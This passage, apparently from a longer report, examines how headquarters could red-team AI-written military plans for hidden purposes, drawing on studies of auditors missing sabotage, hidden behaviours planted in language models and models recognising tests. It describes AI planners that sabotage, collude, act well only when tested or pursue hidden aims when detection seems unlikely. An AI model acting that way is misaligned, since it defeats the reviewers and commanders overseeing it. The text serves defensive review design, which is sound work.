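The closest measurements come from scientific research rather than military planning. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. In 104 audits, 25 people with AI assistance each examined the full record of a project for up to 90 minutes and estimated the chance of sabotage. Given one sabotaged and one honest record, they would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious only 59% of the time, which is not significantly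 better than guessing. The best AI auditors reached about 74%, though with so few projects their lead over the human auditors could be due to chance.

Auditors can catch more sabotage by raising the alarm at a lower level of suspicion, but they then accuse more honest researchers. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this trade-off with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a hypothetical lie detector better than any real one. A sensitive setting catches eight of the spies but also flags 1,598 loyal employees, while a less sensitive setting flags only 39 loyal employees but catches just two spies.

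The table shows what each pair of rates would mean for a commander who started at 5%.

| Source of the rates | Detection | False alarms | Hidden purpose after a warning | Hidden purpose after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 20% | 14% | 2.6% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, higher threshold | 51% | 31% | 8% | 3.6% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, lower threshold | 82% | 73% | 6% | 3.4% |
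| National Research Council, sensitive setting | 80% | 16% | 21% | 1.2% |
| National Research Council, strict setting | 20% | 0.4% | 73% | 4.1% |

When a red team sets a high threshold for raising the alarm, a warning is strong evidence against the plan, but a clean result is almost no evidence that the plan is sound. A commander who hears only that the red team "found the plan suspicious" cannot tell what threshold it used. The red team should report its threshold and keep it the same for every plan.

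A specific finding is more useful than a general suspicion. If the red team reports that the radar's guards leave with the column, the staff can run the substitution test on that order. But Shenoy and colleagues found that auditors fully diagnosed only 17% of the sabotage they encountered. In one project, all five auditors at least partly identified one serious act of sabotage, but none identified the other two. A red team that has found the problem with the radar's guards should therefore keep looking for others. Honest research also contained mistakes that looked suspicious, so a flaw did not prove intent.

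The National Research Council advised agencies that use lie detectors to treat a failed test only as a reason for further investigation. The same advice suits military plans, because at the invented rates a planner is still about 86% likely to be honest after one warning.

### Estimating the rates with planted plans

A headquarters can't measure these rates directly because it has no real plans whose purposes it knows for certain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why such examples are hard to get. An AI system told to act deceptively may only be playing a role. One trained to behave deceptively may have learned a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead without thinking about what the predator believes. Likewise, a planner trained to remove the guards from every radar might do so out of habit, without any aim.

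The headquarters could still get a rough estimate by mixing planted plans in with honest ones and putting them through the whole normal review, not only the AI critic.

Other professions already plant test cases in ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory slipped 973 invented cases into its analysts' work between 2015 and 2018. The analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. A separate division, which reported directly to senior management, prepared the cases and copied the usual packaging and paperwork. Secrecy matters because people may be more careful when they know they are being tested. A military version would need planted plans in the planner's usual format, prepared by someone outside both the planning staff and the red team. That person would also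 have to withdraw each planted plan before anyone acted on it.

Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to test their screeners. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied one airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* and found that screeners caught 88% of these images. But about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The 88% may therefore overstate how well the screeners would find a real weapon. A military plan planted to test reviewers can also overstate their skill if its author makes the hidden purpose too obvious.

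The test also needs many plans. If a red team caught 12 of 20 planted plans, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Narrowing this range to about ten points either way would take more than 90 planted plans, and estimating the false-alarm rate would take about 60 honest ones. Few headquarters could write 90 campaign plans just for a test, so most would have to use smaller problems.

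Reviewers also search differently when bad plans are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a particular letter among similar ones. People tend to miss such targets more often when they seldom appear, and adding known targets to the series reduced these misses. But the improvement was mostly for the kind of letter the researchers planted most often. If a headquarters planted only unguarded radars, its red team might improve mainly at finding unguarded radars. The headquarters should vary the purposes of the planted flaws, for example by having some plans weaken an ally or use up a scarce stock of missiles.

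If half of the test plans were bad, the measured detection rate would probably be higher than the rate in normal work. With a more realistic share of 5%, a headquarters would have to review 1,800 plans to include 90 bad ones. Most headquarters would have to accept the higher share and adjust the measured rate downward.

### Why the test may flatter the review

A detection rate measured with planted plans depends heavily on who planted them and how. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator question them. With its best tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in about 85% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The overall average of 58% implies that the same investigator succeeded in only about 31% of attempts when the model had learned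 from examples of the behaviour. A headquarters that made all its test plans the same way could get a high or a low detection rate and not know which.

A capable planner could also choose when to pursue a hidden purpose. The saboteur in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment rated how easy each attack would be to catch, and its ratings matched the auditors' results moderately well. No human or AI auditor identified any part of the two attacks rated hardest to catch, although the auditors were no less suspicious of those projects. Two attacks are very few, but they suggest that if a planner pursued its hidden purpose only when it expected to escape detection, reviewers would catch it less often than they catch planted plans on average.

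AI systems may recognise the test as well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and coding work came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The study did not examine whether models acted on the difference. But an AI critic that recognised planted plans could work harder on them than on real ones, and a planner could behave perfectly in exercises and pursue its hidden purpose only in a real operation.

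Suppose a better planner cut the review's detection rate from 60% to 20% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. The review would then flag honest and dishonest plans equally often, and the probability of a hidden purpose would stay at 5% whatever the verdict. The headquarters would not see this in its test results, because the planted plans would be as easy to catch as before. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes planners and treat the measured detection rate as an upper limit.

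### A workable order of events

The order of the steps affects how independent the reviewers are. In the port example, a review could run like this:

1. The northern and southern planners write their plans separately from the same order, and neither sees the other's work. The red team writes down the other aims it suspects before it reads either plan.
2. The staff list every difference between the plans, such as the road, the timing and what happens to the radar's guards. They also list the main facts that both plans rely on, since a shared error would not appear among the differences.
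3. Each planner, acting as critic, attacks the other's plan. A separate AI critic attacks both, and all of them submit their objections before seeing anyone else's.
4. The human red team decides what to verify. It starts with the objections that would matter most if true, but saves some time for choices that no critic mentioned, picked at random.
5. The commander receives the findings with the evidence for each, and records why each one was accepted or set aside.

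In the fourth step, people choose what to verify because a critic that controlled the list could keep the team from checking the radar. The random checks make it harder for two colluding planners to protect a choice just by staying silent about it.

For the last step, the best available model is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), a rule for intelligence analysts that Gerber would extend to war plans. It requires analysts to state their assumptions, assess alternatives, explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, acknowledge important contrary information and explain any change from earlier judgements. When two agencies differ significantly, their customers must be told.

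The directive's text does not quite require analysts to record why they rejected an alternative, contrary to Gerber's account, and it applies to analysts, not commanders. Requiring commanders to answer each finding would therefore be a new rule, though it would extend the old one only modestly. An entry might read: "Radar guards leave on day two. Accepted. Guards stay, and the chance of relief falls from 80% to 79%." Another might read: "Bridge may not carry the heaviest vehicles. Set aside, because engineers inspected it yesterday. Reopen if the river rises." The condition about the river follows the directive's advice to name signs that would change a judgement.

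ODNI also defines "very unlikely" as a 5–20% probability and "unlikely" as 20–45%. On the invented figures, a hidden purpose is very unlikely after one warning and still unlikely after two independent ones. Many commanders would probably take the word "warning" alone to mean a much higher probability.

### Lost time, secrecy and good plans rejected

A review takes time, but AI planning may save enough to make up for it. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in an experiment called DASH-3, AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people. Saving 18 minutes on a small tactical problem does not make up for a day of red-teaming. A day is easier to justify for a campaign plan that would have taken the staff weeks. If the garrison has food for twelve days, a one-day review uses up one of them. But the column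 has to assemble and load fuel whichever road it takes, so that work can start during the review. Only the disputed orders, such as moving the radar's guards, have to wait.

Secrecy is harder to answer, because every reviewer is another person who could leak the plan. Before the failed American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in April 1980, the planners considered forming a small review group but decided against it for this reason. As a result, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), the planners criticised their own work, and the Joint Chiefs heard three briefings on a plan that no independent group had tested. William Odom of the National Security Council staff wrote in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group* that secrecy had made most of the other major problems worse.

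The officers who investigated the mission thought that a few carefully chosen reviewers, separate from the planners, would have been worth the extra risk of a leak. They were writing with hindsight, and they accepted that none of their proposals would have guaranteed success. But their remedy suits an opaque plan better than the usual practice of showing each person only one part. A reviewer would have needed both the column's orders and the radar's to see that the radar had lost its guards and to judge whether the column needed them.

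An enemy who obtained the review would have a list of the plan's weak points, which might be more useful than the plan itself. Findings the commander accepts become less dangerous once the staff fix the weaknesses, but findings the commander sets aside may describe weaknesses that remain, so they need the tightest protection. The review's methods also need protection, because anyone who had tampered with a planner could train it to pass a known set of planted plans. The National Research Council gave a similar warning about lie detectors, which it said spies with enough motive and resources might learn to defeat.

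A commander may reject a good plan because a critic made it look suspicious, and supporters of review probably mention this harm least. In the invented example, 190 of the 220 flagged plans are honest. Suppose each flagged plan has an 80% chance of relieving its port and the staff's own alternative has a 60% chance. Rejecting all 220 would stop 30 plans with a hidden purpose but cause 44 more failed reliefs. If the staff instead replaced only the suspect choice in each plan, and each replacement lowered the chance of success by one percentage point, about two more reliefs would fail. This works only if the reviewers can name the suspect choice, which Shenoy and colleagues' auditors usually could not do.

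In DASH-3, evaluators considered 97% of the best AI tool's options viable, compared with 48% of the humans' options. In the earlier DASH-2, AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that some would not have worked.

Finally, a headquarters may hold a review for show. Gerber cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which found that organisations often adopt red teaming "for optics". Requiring written answers to findings makes this harder, but a staff can fill in forms without thinking. Planted plans are a better safeguard if the results go to someone above the commander, because a review held for show will miss most of them. The commander could also write down beforehand what kind of finding would change the plan. If none would, the staff could skip the review. A review that passes every plan gives no information, so a 5%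 chance of a hidden purpose stays at 5%, but the commander may feel safer and stop taking other precautions, such as keeping a reserve near the radar.
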